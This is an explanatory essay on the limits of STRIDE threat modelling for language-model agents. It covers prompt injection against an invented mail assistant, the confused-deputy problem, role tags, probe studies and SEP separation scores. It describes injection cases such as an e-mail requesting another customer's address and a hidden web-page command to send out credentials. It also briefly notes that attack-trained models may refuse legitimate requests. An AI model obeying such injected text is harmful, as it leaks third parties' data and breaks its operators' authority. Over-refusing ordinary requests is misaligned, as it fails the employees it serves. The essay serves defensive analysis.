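# Where STRIDE falls short for AI systems that treat untrusted data as instructions

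## How a STRIDE analysis works, and the example used throughout

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of security threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Software teams go through it while a system is still being designed, to find out what an attacker could do to the finished system. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote the list at Microsoft in 1999, with operating systems, databases and office programs in mind. Teams now also apply it to systems built around language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model may carry out instructions in text it was only meant to read, a problem that hardly existed in 1999.

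Going through such a list is one way to do threat modelling, which means working out from a system's design what could go wrong and what to do about it before an attacker finds the problem.

### Four questions

Adam Shostack, who ran threat modelling at Microsoft, reduces the work to four questions. The team answers "What are we working on?" by describing the system, usually with a diagram, and "What can go wrong?" by listing threats. It answers "What are we going to do about it?" by making a decision on each threat, and "Did we do a good job?" by reviewing its own work.

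Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, defends the exact wording of the questions. Teams that ask "What are we building?" instead of "What are we working on?" tend to include everything they finished years ago, where changes cost the most. Teams that ask how to fix a threat forget that they can also redesign the feature, accept the risk or pass it to someone else. The questions don't mention any specific technology, which is probably why they have been widely adopted. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the body that sets web standards, uses the same four questions.

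STRIDE mainly helps a team answer the second question, "What can go wrong?", though its categories also help with the third, because each one points to certain remedies. A team can also answer the second question by brainstorming without any structure, as Microsoft's teams used to do, but people then list whatever they happen to remember. *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) reported that brainstorming went a lot better once the developers had some structure to work from.

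### The six threats

The structure came from *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), a memo recommending that every Microsoft product team use the list at design time. Experts had published threats before, but *20 Years of STRIDE* (Shostack + Associates) says the memo was new in giving other people a procedure for finding threats themselves.

The STRIDE memo appeared on 1 April 1999 in an internal Microsoft journal. Outsiders could not read it for more than a decade, which made citation errors more likely. The copy now online carries a 2009 copyright line, so the memo is easily misdated by ten years, and a citation that gives 2008 is also wrong. The record was unclear even inside Microsoft, and Shostack (2008) had to correct an earlier version of his own paper, *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, which had credited the wrong authors.

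Each category names a way of destroying one property that a secure system should have, and each property has its usual controls.

| Threat | What happens | Property lost | Usual control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes for someone else, for example with a forged sender address | Authenticity | Authentication: passwords, certificates, digital signatures |
| Tampering | Someone changes data or code without permission | Integrity | Access checks on writing; hashes and signatures that expose a change |
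| Repudiation | Someone does a thing and can plausibly deny it | Non-repudiation | Logs, audits, signed messages |
| Information disclosure | Data reaches someone with no right to see it | Confidentiality | Access control, encryption |
| Denial of service | Legitimate users cannot use the system | Availability | Quotas, limits on requests, spare capacity |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains abilities that nobody granted | Authorisation | Permission checks; giving each component no more rights than it needs |

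Microsoft's own charts use "authentication" for the property in the first row as well as for the control; "authenticity" keeps the two apart.

Repudiation differs from the other five threats because denying an action does not itself break into anything. It lets an attacker or a dishonest user get away with what they did. Elevation of privilege is the broadest of the six and usually the worst. It covers both a stranger on the internet running commands on a server and an employee acquiring an administrator's rights.

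The last column is the reason for sorting threats. Microsoft engineer Larry Osterman argued in his post *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* (2007) that each category has its own set of remedies, so a team that has categorized a threat should know how to deal with it. He conceded that the categories overlap a great deal. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, has an example of this overlap in its analysis of a database that collects a company's sales figures. An attacker who deletes a machine from the list of permitted senders stops a salesperson from registering sales, which could be classed as tampering or denial of service. The article classes it as tampering and advises readers not to worry about the choice. That advice is sound as long as either label leads to a control that works.

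Some harms fit none of STRIDE's six categories. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a textbook chapter co-written by the person who put the acronym together, gives the example of a medical device that injures a patient because of a configuration error. No letter stands for physical damage, and the chapter half-seriously proposes adding a second D.

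### Drawing the system

A team needs something to apply the list to, and the usual choice is a data flow diagram. It shows a system as four kinds of element:

- outside parties, meaning people or other systems beyond the team's control;
- processes, meaning running code;
- data stores, such as files and databases, where data rests;
- data flows, the arrows along which data moves between the others.

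Threat modellers add trust boundaries to the diagram as dotted lines where data passes between parts that are trusted to different degrees. Shostack defined a trust boundary in 2008 as a place where the two sides operate at different privilege levels. Hernan and colleagues say more bluntly that it means you do not trust what is on the other side. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* now advises developers that data crossing a trust boundary may need to be validated or kept out altogether.

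Drawing the diagram already reveals problems. In the sales example, the first version showed figures flowing into the analysis database but not out of it, because the customer who ordered the system had not mentioned anyone reading them. Someone obviously would read them, and that person could leak them. Hernan and colleagues therefore tell modellers to give every store a writer and a reader, and to put a process between any person and any disk.

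With the diagram done, the team takes its elements one at a time. Microsoft's early sessions did this with all six threats for every element, and Osterman recalled in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* that the results were haphazard. Then the engineers noticed that some threats make sense only for some kinds of element. A data store just holds data. It runs at no privilege level, so it has no privilege for an attacker to elevate. An attacker can impersonate a human being, and a human being can deny having done something, but crashing or reconfiguring the human being is outside the scope of software design. The resulting method goes by the name of STRIDE-per-element:

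| Element | S | T | R | I | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
| Process | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Data store | | ✓ | logs only | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Data flow | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |

Logs get the extra letter, R, because they are the usual defence against repudiation. An attacker who deletes the log, or floods it with junk entries, can deny everything else they did. The R for stores appears in Osterman's 2007 post but not in the 2006 article.

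The table was derived from experience rather than logic. In his 2008 paper, Shostack traces it to an unpublished study in which Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard reviewed recorded vulnerabilities from the public CVE list and the files of Microsoft's security response centre. Shostack did not claim that the table would hold everywhere. It reflected the kinds of fault for which Microsoft issues updates, and he expected organisations with other kinds of software to extend or replace it.

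### A case where the method works

Suppose a shop has a web page where customers can look up an order and change the delivery address. The diagram has one outside party (the customer), one process (the web application), and two data stores (the orders database and a log). Five data flows connect them, running from the customer to the application and back, from the application to the database and back, and from the application to the log. The trust boundary separates the customer from everything else.

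The table now produces the work list. The customer gets two entries, the application six, the database three, the log four, and the five flows three each, which makes thirty. That is a lot for a web page. *TRACE* (2026), which surveys threat modelling methods before proposing its own, lists among STRIDE's known weaknesses that threats multiply and that it has no built-in way to rank them. Most of the thirty are easy to address, though. Somebody might pose as the customer, so the page needs a login. Somebody might read or alter the address as it crosses the internet, so the page uses an encrypted connection. A customer might deny having changed the address, so the application writes each change to the log. Somebody might swamp the page with requests, so the application limits how many it accepts from one source.

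The entry for elevation of privilege at the application takes some thought. The address field accepts any text, and the application has to pass that text to the database, which runs commands written in a query language called SQL. If the programmer pasted the customer's text directly into a query, a customer could type something that the database would execute as part of the command, and could then read or delete every order in the shop. This attack is called SQL injection. Microsoft's *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling* recommends validating all input at trust boundaries to prevent attacks like this.

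A parameterised query is a stronger remedy than inspecting the input. The programmer writes the query with a placeholder for the address, and the application sends the query and the customer's text separately. The database fixes the structure of the query before it inserts the text. The text can't change that structure, so if a customer types a command, the database treats it as a delivery address.

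So the method did its job here. It led the team to the right flow and the right process, the category pointed to a family of controls, and one of the controls closes that path for good. This is not to say that a team can tick thirty boxes and call the page secure. Hernan and colleagues admitted that nobody could prove a system safe from the safety of its parts, since threats often appear only when someone joins the parts together. Microsoft's guidance for developers adds that STRIDE is no substitute for thinking like an attacker. (Shostack had found that advice meaningless to many of the engineers who received it. He suggested that security experts try thinking like a professional chef.)

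This success depends on the assumption that code determines what a component does with its input. The shop's programmer decided in advance that text from the address field goes into the address column, and the customer who writes the text has no say in that. If the customer's text does take control, the code contains a mistake that someone can correct.

Kohnfelder and Garg knew that data can turn into instructions. Under elevation of privilege, their memo lists "running untrusted data as native code in a trusted process". Their example is the buffer overrun, in which an over-long input overflows into neighbouring memory and can run as part of the program. They treated this as a bug, which it is in ordinary software. Osterman later wrote that the threats against a given design are static, a reasonable assumption about a system whose design determines its behaviour.

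### What a language model does with its input

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats the process until the response is complete. This picking, called sampling, usually involves chance, so the same input can produce different outputs. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, points out that this makes debugging harder, because a new run may not reproduce the tokens that caused the problem.

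The context is all the text that the model receives for one response. It normally includes the developer's instructions and the user's request, and may include documents the software has retrieved.

On its own, a model can only produce text. To let it act, a developer describes tools in the context, such as one that sends e-mail. The model can then produce a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names the tool and gives the details, such as an address and a message. An ordinary program reads the tool call and carries it out. The result goes into the context, and the model runs again. A language model connected to tools in this way is called an agent.

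An agent's developer writes the tools and the instructions, but no code specifies what the model will do when it receives a particular e-mail. An agent differs from the shop's web page in this respect.

A data flow diagram does not show the difference. Shostack says in the same paper that these diagrams need no extension for language models. A model is drawn as one more process.

### The mail assistant

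The running example is an invented agent that answers an employee's mail. It reads incoming messages, looks up customer records and sends replies.

Its diagram has two outside parties. One is the employee. The other is the outside correspondent, who could be anybody able to send an e-mail to the company. There are three processes: an application that assembles the context, the language model itself, and a tool runner that carries out the model's tool calls. There are two stores, the mailbox and the customer records. Nine flows connect them:

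| Flow | From | To | What moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correspondent | Mailbox | Incoming e-mail |
| 2 | Mailbox | Application | Messages awaiting a reply |
| 3 | Employee | Application | The employee's request |
| 4 | Application | Model | The context |
| 5 | Model | Tool runner | The model's output, including tool calls |
| 6 | Customer records | Tool runner | A customer's details |
| 7 | Tool runner | Application | Tool results, and any text meant for the employee |
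| 8 | Tool runner | Correspondent | The reply |
| 9 | Application | Employee | An account of what the assistant did |

In normal use, a customer writes to ask when an order will arrive (flow 1), and the employee tells the assistant to deal with the message (flow 3). The application fetches the message from the mailbox (flow 2), combines it with the developer's instructions and the employee's request, and sends the combined text to the model (flow 4). The model produces a tool call requesting the customer's record (flow 5). The tool runner reads the record (flow 6) and passes it to the application (flow 7), which adds it to the context and runs the model again (flow 4). The model then produces a tool call to send a reply with the delivery date (flow 5), and the tool runner sends it (flow 8). The tool runner returns the result, the model runs once more, and its closing summary passes through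 the tool runner and the application to the employee (flows 5, 7 and 9).

The trust boundary separates the correspondent from everything else. Flow 1 crosses it on the way in and flow 8 on the way out. The employee is on the trusted side, along with the mailbox and the customer records, but still counts as an outside party because no code controls what a person does. The diagram has sixteen elements, near the bottom of the range of 10 to 150 that Shostack reported for a typical diagram at Microsoft.

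## How a language model comes to obey text it was given as data

The shop's address field became safe from SQL injection when the programmer stopped pasting customers' text into database queries. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 for making a model follow instructions from someone without the authority to give them. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named it after SQL injection because the two share an underlying problem. They do, but the fix for SQL injection relies on the database keeping commands separate from data, which a language model doesn't do.

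### How a database keeps a command apart from an address

Suppose the shop's application builds its query by concatenation, joining pieces of text end to end: the programmer's command to change an address, an opening quotation mark, whatever the customer typed, a closing quotation mark, and the condition that limits the change to one order. The database receives a single string and uses the quotation marks to find where the address ends. If the customer's text contains a quotation mark, the address ends there and the database reads the rest as SQL. An attacker could use this to cancel the condition and change the address on every order. *Preventing SQL Injections* (2018), an article about the database PostgreSQL, traces the attack to a server that wrongly processes one of a query's values as part of the query's text.

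PostgreSQL's *Overview* of its protocol describes two ways of sending a command. In the simple one, the application sends a string, and the database parses it and executes it immediately. Parsing means working out which words name the operation, which name the table, and which are values. In the extended one, which parameterised queries use, the database parses the command first, then binds the values to its placeholders, and then executes it. The customer's address arrives at the binding step, after parsing has finished. According to PostgreSQL's *PREPARE* reference page, the main purpose of preparing a statement is to avoid parsing and planning the same command repeatedly, so security wasn't the main reason for this order.

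Parameterised queries have limits. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column, so a programmer who lets customers choose how to sort their orders needs a fixed list of permitted choices. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a developer guide from a non-profit security foundation, warns that attackers can enter a different valid value, such as somebody else's order number, if the application never checks whose order it is. A programmer can close both gaps with ordinary code.

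### One e-mail on its way into the context

Suppose someone emails the company to ask when an order will arrive. In a later paragraph of the same email, the sender asks the mail assistant to look up a different customer and put that person's home address in the reply.

The e-mail travels to the application like any other message (flows 1 and 2). As with the shop's web page, a program moves the string without interpreting it.

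The application then assembles the context. In the format OpenAI (2025) published for its open models, gpt-oss, the application puts each piece of text into a message with a header that names its role, such as developer, user or tool. Special markers show where each message begins and ends and separate the header from the content. A library joins the messages and converts them into a single list of numbers, one for each token. The markers become numbers in the same list. For the mail assistant, the list starts with the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions, followed by the employee's request and then the whole e-mail, including the paragraph about the other customer.

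This is also concatenation, but more careful than the shop's. The software inserts the markers, and if it encodes the e-mail as plain text, anything a correspondent types that looks like a marker becomes ordinary tokens. The e-mail therefore can't close its own message the way the customer's quotation mark closed the address. If the next component were a parser that relied on the markers, the attack would fail.

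The next component is the model (flow 4), which only predicts the next token. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) points out that text from trusted and untrusted sources passes through the same layers of the network, with no hard boundary between instructions and data. The markers, the developer's instructions and the words of the e-mail all influence the result. The database was set to change an address before it received the address, but no step before the model's calculation determines what the assistant will do.

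Further along, the tool runner parses the model's output (flow 5) and checks that it contains a valid tool call. A developer can also force the output into a valid format during sampling. But a request for the other customer's record is a valid tool call. The tool runner cannot trace the call to the sentence in the context that led to it, so it reads the record (flow 6) and passes it back for the model to use in the reply.

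The assistant has to let the e-mail affect its actions, because the e-mail determines which order to look up and what kind of answer the customer needs. The developer therefore can't treat the e-mail as just a value, whereas the shop's database can store an address without regard to what it means. Willison says that following instructions in content is what makes language models useful.

The model may still send the delivery date and ignore the rest. Whether it obeys the paragraph depends on its training and partly on chance in sampling, whereas the outcome with the parameterised query followed from the way the system was built.

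### An inherently confusable deputy

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. David C warns against the comparison but grants that the two attacks look alike. For example, a recruiter might have a model score CVs, and a candidate might hide a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve it. The candidate's data then works as an instruction, much as data does in SQL injection or in the buffer overruns that Kohnfelder and Garg listed in their memo.

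In older attacks such as SQL injection, the machine processes data and instructions differently, so engineers can enforce the difference once they find where the two were mixed. A language model doesn't process them differently, because "there is only ever 'next token'". David C concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated the way SQL injection can be.

Many security professionals with a background in web applications assume that prompt injection is like SQL injection, so they will look for an equivalent of the parameterised query. Even with that fix, SQL injection remained a serious problem for a long time. It was known in the 1990s, but when attacks peaked around 2010, databases had become a core part of many websites, and few of those sites had protected themselves. David C fears that companies now adding language models to most of their applications will repeat this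 experience, but without an eventual fix.

The architecture of a language model makes no distinction between data and instructions, but a model might still learn one in training, as it learns many distinctions that nobody built into it. David C describes such training as laying the distinction over a technology that inherently lacks it. That's a fair description, but it leaves open how reliable the learned distinction can become, which researchers have tried to settle with measurements and proofs. Until somebody shows that it is reliable, a security engineer has good reason to plan as if it weren't.

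David C proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead. A confused deputy is a component tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The original was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy recalls an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. Users could also ask it for debugging output and name a file to receive it. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing data.

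Hardy couldn't find a faulty line of code. The compiler was correct until somebody gave it the extra permission. It then had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence to write in its own directory, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Checking file names wouldn't have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have a legitimate reason to write there.

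Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities before opening a file, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities. A capability is a reference to a file that also carries the right to use it. With capabilities, the user gives the compiler a capability for the debugging file. A user who has no capability for the billing file can't give one to the compiler, so the attack can't begin. The compiler uses its own capability only for the statistics.

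The mail assistant is in the compiler's position. It can read customer records because the company lets it, and a stranger who can't read them gets it to do so on the stranger's behalf. But Hardy's remedy depends on how the compiler's code is divided. One part writes statistics and another writes debugging output, and the programmer knows which authority each part needs. The assistant has no such parts, and the same calculation produces every tool call from the combined text of the developer, the employee and the stranger. A developer could give the model two capabilities, one for the employee's business and one for the stranger's, but the model would then have to choose between them, and the stranger's e-mail would influence that choice.

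Capabilities still work outside the model. When ordinary code opens a stranger's mail, it can withhold the model's right to look up other customers. This limits the harm, but the model remains just as prone to confusing data with instructions.

### Role tags and the ranking of instructions

The headers in the context, which researchers call role tags, are the main attempt to teach a model the missing distinction. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces them to a formatting trick. Early language models continued whatever text they received, so a model given an arithmetic problem might respond with another problem. Users got around this by typing labels for a user and an assistant, which made an answer the most likely continuation. Developers later replaced the typed labels with markers that only the software inserts, and added more roles as needed.

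The gpt-oss format has five roles. From highest rank to lowest, they are:

| Role | What its messages hold | In the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System | Basic settings, such as the date and built-in tools | The same |
| Developer | Instructions and descriptions of tools | How to answer mail; the tools for looking up records and sending replies |
| User | Input from the person using the system | The employee's request |
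| Assistant | The model's own output, including its reasoning | Draft replies and tool calls |
| Tool | Results of tool calls | Customer records |

The correspondent's e-mail also belongs in the bottom row because it is outside material, but a developer who pastes it into the user's message gives it the same rank as the employee's request.

The tags only help if the model has learned to follow the ranking. Developers train it on conversations in which a lower-ranked message conflicts with a higher-ranked one, and reward the response that follows the higher-ranked one. Wallace and colleagues proposed this kind of training in 2024 under the name "instruction hierarchy". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes the goal as a chain of command that includes applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Someone who merely writes an e-mail is not part of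 that chain. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, also asks models to use good judgment where their instructions don't address a situation, while staying faithful to human intent. That presumably makes it more important for a model to identify correctly whose intent a text expresses.

All of this is training. No program stands between the tags and the model's output to enforce the ranking.

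### What the role probes found

Earlier studies had found that moving an instruction from one role to another often leaves a model's output unchanged. This could be because the role tag fails to register inside the model, or because it registers and the model follows the lower-ranked text anyway. Both would produce the same output, so Ye and colleagues measured the model's internal state.

Ye and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a token's role from the numbers inside the network at that token. For each model, they took 250 passages of neutral web text and made five versions of each, identical except for the role tag around the text, so the probe could only learn what difference the tag makes. Ordinary conversations would not have worked as training data because tag and style always go together in them: text with a user tag also sounds like a user. The researchers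 also controlled for position and left the tags' own tokens out of the training data. For any token, the finished probe gives the probability that it belongs to each role.

They then tried the probe on a short conversation about growing tomatoes, which they had generated with gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. It contained a user's questions, the model's answers and the reasoning the model produced before answering. With the correct tags, the reasoning scored on average an 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning, while the user's text scored 3% on the same measure. With all tags removed, the reasoning still scored 83%. Finally, they put the entire conversation inside user tags, which made practically no difference. The reasoning scored 85% again, and only 2% as user text.

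That experiment used one conversation and one model. In a second experiment, closer to the mail assistant's problem, Ye and colleagues put user-written text from 200 conversations inside tool tags and tested four open models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters. If the tags worked, the probability of "user" should have fallen to about zero.

| Model | "User" score with user tags | "User" score with tool tags | "Tool" score with tool tags |
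|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tags have some effect, but in all four models the style of the text matters much more. Position matters in a similar way for system messages. On gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the context scored close to 100% as system text, while a genuine system message placed a hundred tokens in scored about 5%.

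Ye and colleagues then tested whether this affects what an agent does. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to send a file of login credentials to an outside server. The command stayed the same, but the text around it varied across 212 versions. Over 1,000 trials, they compared the agent's behaviour with the probability that the probe assigned to the command being user text. The attack succeeded in 2% of trials in the lowest-probability group and 70% in the highest.

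Some of the 212 versions may have been better attacks for reasons unrelated to roles. Ye and colleagues partly checked this and found that the probe's score still predicted success after they accounted for the role that the surrounding text claimed for the command. But the trials reused the same versions and ten web pages, so they provide less evidence than 1,000 independent attacks would. The researchers also changed the text and observed the internal state. Changing the internal state directly while keeping the text the same would have given stronger evidence that the confusion causes the obedience.

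Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, have since tried an adapted role probe on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They ran 2,000 attacks on each and scored how well the probe separated attacks from harmless inputs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For successful attacks the score was 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma, and for failed attacks it was 0.63 and 0.76. The link between role confusion and success therefore appears on these models too, although the difference on Gemma is small. Their probe also measured resemblance to system text, whereas Ye and colleagues measured resemblance to user text. A different measure, of how far the model's attention moves away from the original instruction, identified successful attacks better on both models (0.95 and 0.89). Role confusion may therefore be only part of how an attack succeeds, or a sign of something else.

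A high probe score means only that the model's internal state resembles the state that a certain tag produces. Ye and colleagues go further and conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", that is, in the model's internal representations. But the probe measures only the features that distinguished the tags on neutral text, and a model could record the true tag in other features and make little use of it. Training a probe on text whose style and tag conflict would be one way to find out. Nobody outside the companies can run such probes on closed models like GPT-6 or Claude, because they require access to the network's internals.

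### Recognising a source and recognising an attack

A model can resist the paragraph in the correspondent's e-mail for two reasons, which Ye and colleagues call role perception and attack memorisation. With role perception, the model identifies the paragraph as e-mail content and treats any request in it, however it is worded, as information about what the correspondent wants. With attack memorisation, the model refuses the request because it resembles the many requests for other people's data in its training data. This second defence fails if the attacker finds an unfamiliar wording or asks for something that doesn't sound like an attack.

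Both models score equally high on a test of known attacks. Attackers who adapt to a model's responses can distinguish them. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which such attackers came close to 100% success against models with near-perfect scores on standard tests. They conclude from this and their probe results that current defences rely on memorisation. The evidence is fairly good for the four models they probed, but indirect for the strongest commercial models.

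A model may recognise an attack and still fail to defend against it. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It covered 634 steps in which an agent had encountered an injected instruction and a probe had detected this from the model's internal state. In 47% of those steps, the model explicitly noted the risk but did not act defensively.

Developers can keep adding new attacks to the training data, which helps against older attacks but can also make the model refuse legitimate requests. The employee may have a good reason to ask the assistant to send a customer's record to a colleague, but a model that has learned to distrust such requests wherever they come from may refuse.

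## Whether instructions and data can be separated inside a model

Ye and colleagues looked for the missing distinction between instructions and data in the numbers inside a network, which outsiders can't do with closed models. A simpler test, which needs only the model's output, is to put the same sentence once among the instructions and once in the data and compare the responses. A model that separates the two well carries out the sentence when it is among the instructions and only processes it when it is in the data.

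### The separation score

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, turned this comparison into a score. They describe a model as a function g with two inputs, an instruction s and some data d, which returns a probability for every possible response. They then add a short extra instruction x, which they call a probe. (It has nothing to do with Ye and colleagues' role probes, which are classifiers.) The separation score is the average, over many combinations of s, d and x, of

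D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

where D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In the first term the probe belongs to the data, and in the second it belongs to the instruction. A model that simply joined its two inputs, as the shop's unsafe query joined the command and the address, would receive the same string both times and score zero.

Nobody can calculate D for a real model, because there are too many possible responses. Zverev and colleagues therefore use probes whose one-word answer is unlikely to appear otherwise. In one item, the model has to classify the sentiment of a sentence about a disappointing product launch, and the probe asks for the name of a group of crows. The answer is "murder", so if that word appears in the response, the model has almost certainly answered the probe. With the probe in the data, GPT-4 rated the sentence negative and added that a group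 of crows is a murder. GPT-3.5 responded only with "neutral", which is a poor classification but shows good separation because it doesn't answer the probe.

For the practical version of the score, let n be the number of probes. Let A be the number that the model answers when they are in the instruction, and B the number of those A that it leaves unanswered when they are in the data. Then:

separation = B / A

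utility = A / n

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 probes in the instruction position, but leaves 27 of those 90 unanswered in the data position and answers the other 63 in both. Its separation is 27/90 = 0.30 and its utility is 90/100 = 0.90. The ten probes that it couldn't or wouldn't answer as instructions don't count towards separation, because failing to answer them in the data isn't evidence that the model separates instructions from data.

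The dataset is called SEP, for "Should it be Executed or Processed?", and has 9,160 items. Zverev and colleagues wrote 30 types of task and 100 probes by hand, and used GPT-4 to generate the subtasks and texts. Each probe goes at the beginning or end of its part at random, so that its position there doesn't bias the result.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Zverev and colleagues tested nine models, all of them now old. They also looked for the best prompt for each model, for example one that wraps the data in tags and forbids the model to follow instructions there. Six of the nine show the pattern:

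| Model | Separation | Utility | Separation, best prompt | Utility, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 83.3% | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 79.2% | 89.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8% | 86.0% | 49.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3% | 83.3% | 62.6% | 59.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% | 84.8% | 30.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% | 36.7% | 92.4% | 15.3% |

More capable models were no better at separating instructions from data. Within a model family, the weaker model usually scored higher, perhaps because it struggles to do two tasks at once and so ignores the probe. Gemma-2B, the clearest case, reached 92.4% separation with its best prompt, but that figure covers only the 15.3% of probes that it answered when they were given as instructions.

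The low scores in the first column are partly due to the test's design. None of the models had a separate input for data, so Zverev and colleagues put the instruction in the system message and the data in the user's message. Developers train models to do what users ask, so a model that answers a question about crows in a user's message is arguably behaving correctly. GPT-4's score rose to 95.3% when the prompt explained the arrangement, which is consistent with this, though GPT-4 may also have had an advantage because it helped write the dataset. Even then, it answered hundreds of probes despite instructions in the prompt to ignore them.

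Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour) raised the seven open models' average separation from 37.5% to 95.5%. But their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%, meaning that many of them had learned to skip the extra question wherever it appeared.

Published SEP scores for 2026 models are hard to find. *Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) reports 24.3% separation and 92.5% utility for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Penman corrected the original grading program, which searched for the answer as a string of letters and so could match a short answer inside an unrelated word. The score is similar to the starting scores of Llama-3 and GPT-4, but the grader and set-up differ too much for a close comparison. One small model is also weak evidence about the largest commercial models.

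SEP's probes are harmless, undisguised questions, so the score measures how a model ordinarily behaves, not how well it resists an attacker. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) turned the same items into an attack test on Qwen3.6-27B. They presented each probe in six ways and counted the item as broken if any of them worked, which happened with 99.4% of items. Because one success in six attempts is enough, subtracting that figure from 100% does not give a separation score. Training the model with an earlier defence reduced the figure to 28.9%, but an attacker model trained against the defended version still broke 94.0% of items.

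### Marking data where its author can't reach

Zverev and several of the same colleagues concluded that the solution probably had to be a change to the model's architecture. A network first converts each token into an embedding, a list of often several thousand numbers. A standard model uses the same embedding for a token wherever it appears, so "send" in the developer's instructions and "send" in the correspondent's e-mail enter the network as identical lists, apart from whatever the model encodes about their positions.

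*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees. It divides the numbers in each embedding into pairs and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a), so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The rotation preserves the distances between words, and with them much of what the network has learned about meaning, but gives a data token a different embedding from the same token in an instruction. The application decides which tokens to rotate, so nothing a correspondent types can produce an unrotated token.

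A model that has never been trained on rotated tokens has to learn what they mean, so Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six open models on about 52,000 ordinary tasks, each with an instruction and often some data. None of the tasks contained attacks. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same tasks without the rotation, but with special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining which part was the instruction and which was the data.

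Separation was higher with the rotation in every model. The gain ranged from 12.3 percentage points in Llama 2 7B (from 68.7% to 81.0%) to 44.1 points in Mistral 7B. Mistral's gain is the least convincing because its utility on SEP fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. Zverev and colleagues attribute this drop to a brittle measure, and Mistral did not get worse on a separate test of general helpfulness. In Qwen3 8B, separation rose from 45.3% to 71.4% and utility from 58.9% to 66.3%.

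The attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their goal, also fell. On the text part of BIPIA, a benchmark with commands hidden in e-mails, web pages and tables, the average over the six models fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. StruQ tests whether an attacker can make the model print a set word. On its in-distribution version, which puts the command after the data, the average fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. The size of this drop varied widely by model. The rate fell from 47.0% to 8.1% for Qwen3 8B, but only from 43.3% to 41.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

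In a trained ASIDE model, Zverev and colleagues gave the probe's tokens the unrotated embeddings and changed nothing else. The model then carried out the probe almost twice as often. The wording was the same, so it can't explain the difference, and the internal mark does affect whether these models follow an instruction. Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion lacked this kind of evidence.

All six models were small, with between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and every test was a single exchange, whereas the mail assistant needs several rounds of tool calls to answer one message. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues adapted ASIDE to gpt-oss-20b in October 2026 and found that the model lost the ability to produce usable tool calls. It completed 10% of the users' tasks on one agent benchmark and close to none on three others. This was the best of several adaptations they tried,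 though a different training set might have worked better.

Shilov and colleagues' own method changes attention, the step that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the current calculation, and leaves the embeddings as they are. A model has many attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights. The method gives each head a few adjustable gates that scale its attention to trusted and untrusted tokens. If a head gave equal weight to the employee's request and the stranger's paragraph, and its gate multiplied the stranger's part by 0.1, the employee's request would get 91% of the weight between them. Other heads can still attend to the stranger's paragraph, so the model can still read the e-mail.

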